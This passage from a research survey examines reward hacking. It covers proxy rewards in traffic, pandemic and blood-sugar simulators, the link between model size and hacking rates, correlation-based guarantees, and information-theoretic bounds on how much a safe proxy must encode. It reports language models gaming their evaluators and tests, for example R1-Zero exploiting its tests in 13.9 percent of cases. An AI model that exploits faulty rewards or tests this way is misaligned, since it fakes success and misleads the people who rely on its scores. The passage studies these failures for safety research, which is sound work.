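Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal a harmful one. They used a small network with acceptable behavior as the trusted policy and measured how differently other networks acted in the same situations. They scored each measure of distance by how often it placed a harmful policy further from the trusted one than an acceptable policy, where guessing would score 50 percent. One measure scored 89 percent on one traffic task but only 45 percent on the COVID task. Another scored 88 percent on the COVID task and 57 percent on a traffic task. Every measure they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, as one would expect if harm depends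 on the direction of a change as well as its size.

Larger models tended to exploit faulty rewards less in *SpecBench* and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, so later results don't support a general rule that they exploit them more. But making the model larger didn't fix a bad reward. In the multimodal experiments, a reward based only on outcomes still pushed the model in the wrong direction at 32 billion parameters, while one that took account of the answer brought an average improvement at every size.

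*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) adds newer evidence for sudden thresholds. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show, when questioned directly, some grasp of how to exploit the evaluator. Past that threshold, base models from three families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, hacked at similar rates of between 45 and 50 percent. Size seems to matter here because a model must be large enough to find the exploit.

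The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no conclusion about size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It instead cites a comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. The two have the same architecture, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found that directly optimizing the reward raised the visible score but didn't improve, and sometimes worsened, a hidden measure of safety.

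### Staying where the proxy works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses three of Pan and colleagues' simulators but defines a good proxy differently. Designers usually have some ordinary behavior in mind when they choose a proxy. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Wahi's proxy B doesn't meet this requirement, so it wouldn't count as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy that does meet it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

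From the correlation they derive a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that has no correlation with the true reward under that policy. For a new policy, the average of this error can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, takes the ratio of how often the new and old policies reach a situation and take an action there, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the base policy's behavior. Rearranging gives

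$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If the same proxy gain took a divergence of 4, the guarantee would drop to −0.08. The formula doesn't include the number of samples or the size of the hypothesis class.

The guarantee compares the situations that policies reach, whereas the usual KL penalty for language models compares only the probabilities of their actions. This matters because a small change in how a car steers can put it in a very different place a minute later. Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments on traffic, the pandemic, blood sugar and language model training. Limiting the change in situations gave a better true reward in every environment, and the results were less sensitive to the strength of the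 penalty with chi-squared divergence than with KL.

A designer still has to know the correlation, which is hard without access to the true reward. The correlation also depends on which agents' behavior one measures. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, it was generally lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, but it was still positive in most cases where hacking occurred.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

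In their work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. A designer gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$ for the true reward $r^*$ over outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The second knows the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary reward. They expect the second to do much more damage because it will skillfully rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$,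 which lies between the expected true rewards of these two agents.

Let $\bar V$ be the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary reward, and $\bar\sigma$ its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would bring it about. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

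$$\frac1p\;\mathrm{KL}\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. The KL divergence here is between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads.

A simplified case shows where the factor of $1/p$ comes from. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into $1/p$ groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The agent will discover which one, but the designer has to write the proxy beforehand. The proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome highest in nearly every group, which requires additional information for each group.

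If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, each group takes about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is far more than people could supply by comparing pairs of answers, at one bit per comparison. But it is much smaller than the pretraining text, which also contains information about what people want, though nobody knows how much.

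Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure. In their example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is the full record of everything that happens to the company. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, they say, and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of terabytes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not those needed to write one down. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that takes about 10 bits. The larger figure would be correct only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

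The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another, even one that differs by a single character. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into categories whose members have the same reward. Attainability then refers to a whole category. If a capable agent could bring about some category, such as "the software keeps working", in half of all possible worlds, the same calculation gives less than 5 bits.

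They argue that categories wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. Their calculation assumes that in any given world, either every outcome in a category is possible or none is. This seems unlikely for detailed records. A log of a year in which the software kept working contains timestamps and customer requests that the agent doesn't control, so the agent may easily bring about some such log even though it has almost no chance of producing a particular one. The required information could therefore be a few bits or billions, depending on how well human preferences generalize, which the theorem doesn't settle.

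Adding policies doesn't raise the bound either. It can only make an outcome more attainable, so the bound falls if nothing else changes. An agent that could bring about any outcome would need to know only one safe outcome. The danger in this model comes from an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy in a world the designer couldn't foresee. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer could avoid part of the problem by correcting the proxy as the agent acts. They also note that current systems, whose parameters usually stay fixed after training, don't explicitly maximize a reward when people use them.

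Their other main result concerns a weaker search. Let $P_0$ choose evenly among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about this particular world or its true reward. The agent picks a distribution over policies that maximizes $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from $P_0$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger search. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than $P_0$. The result requires only that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value.

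This modest result holds because, for a very small $\lambda$, the change in expected true reward is $\lambda$ times the covariance between the policies' proxy rewards and true rewards. Optimizing slightly for any proxy whose covariance with the true reward is positive, averaged over possible worlds, therefore raises expected true reward. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, and because it lets the designer choose a suitable proxy, it doesn't establish whether the one already in use would help.

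*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that AI developers need a firm limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Wahi's flexible reweighting uses the same formula as the policy search, but applies it to outputs. Under proxy A, as $\lambda$ increases from about 6 to 20, true reward falls from its peak of 0.67 to 0.40, while proxy reward rises from 0.79 to 0.92.
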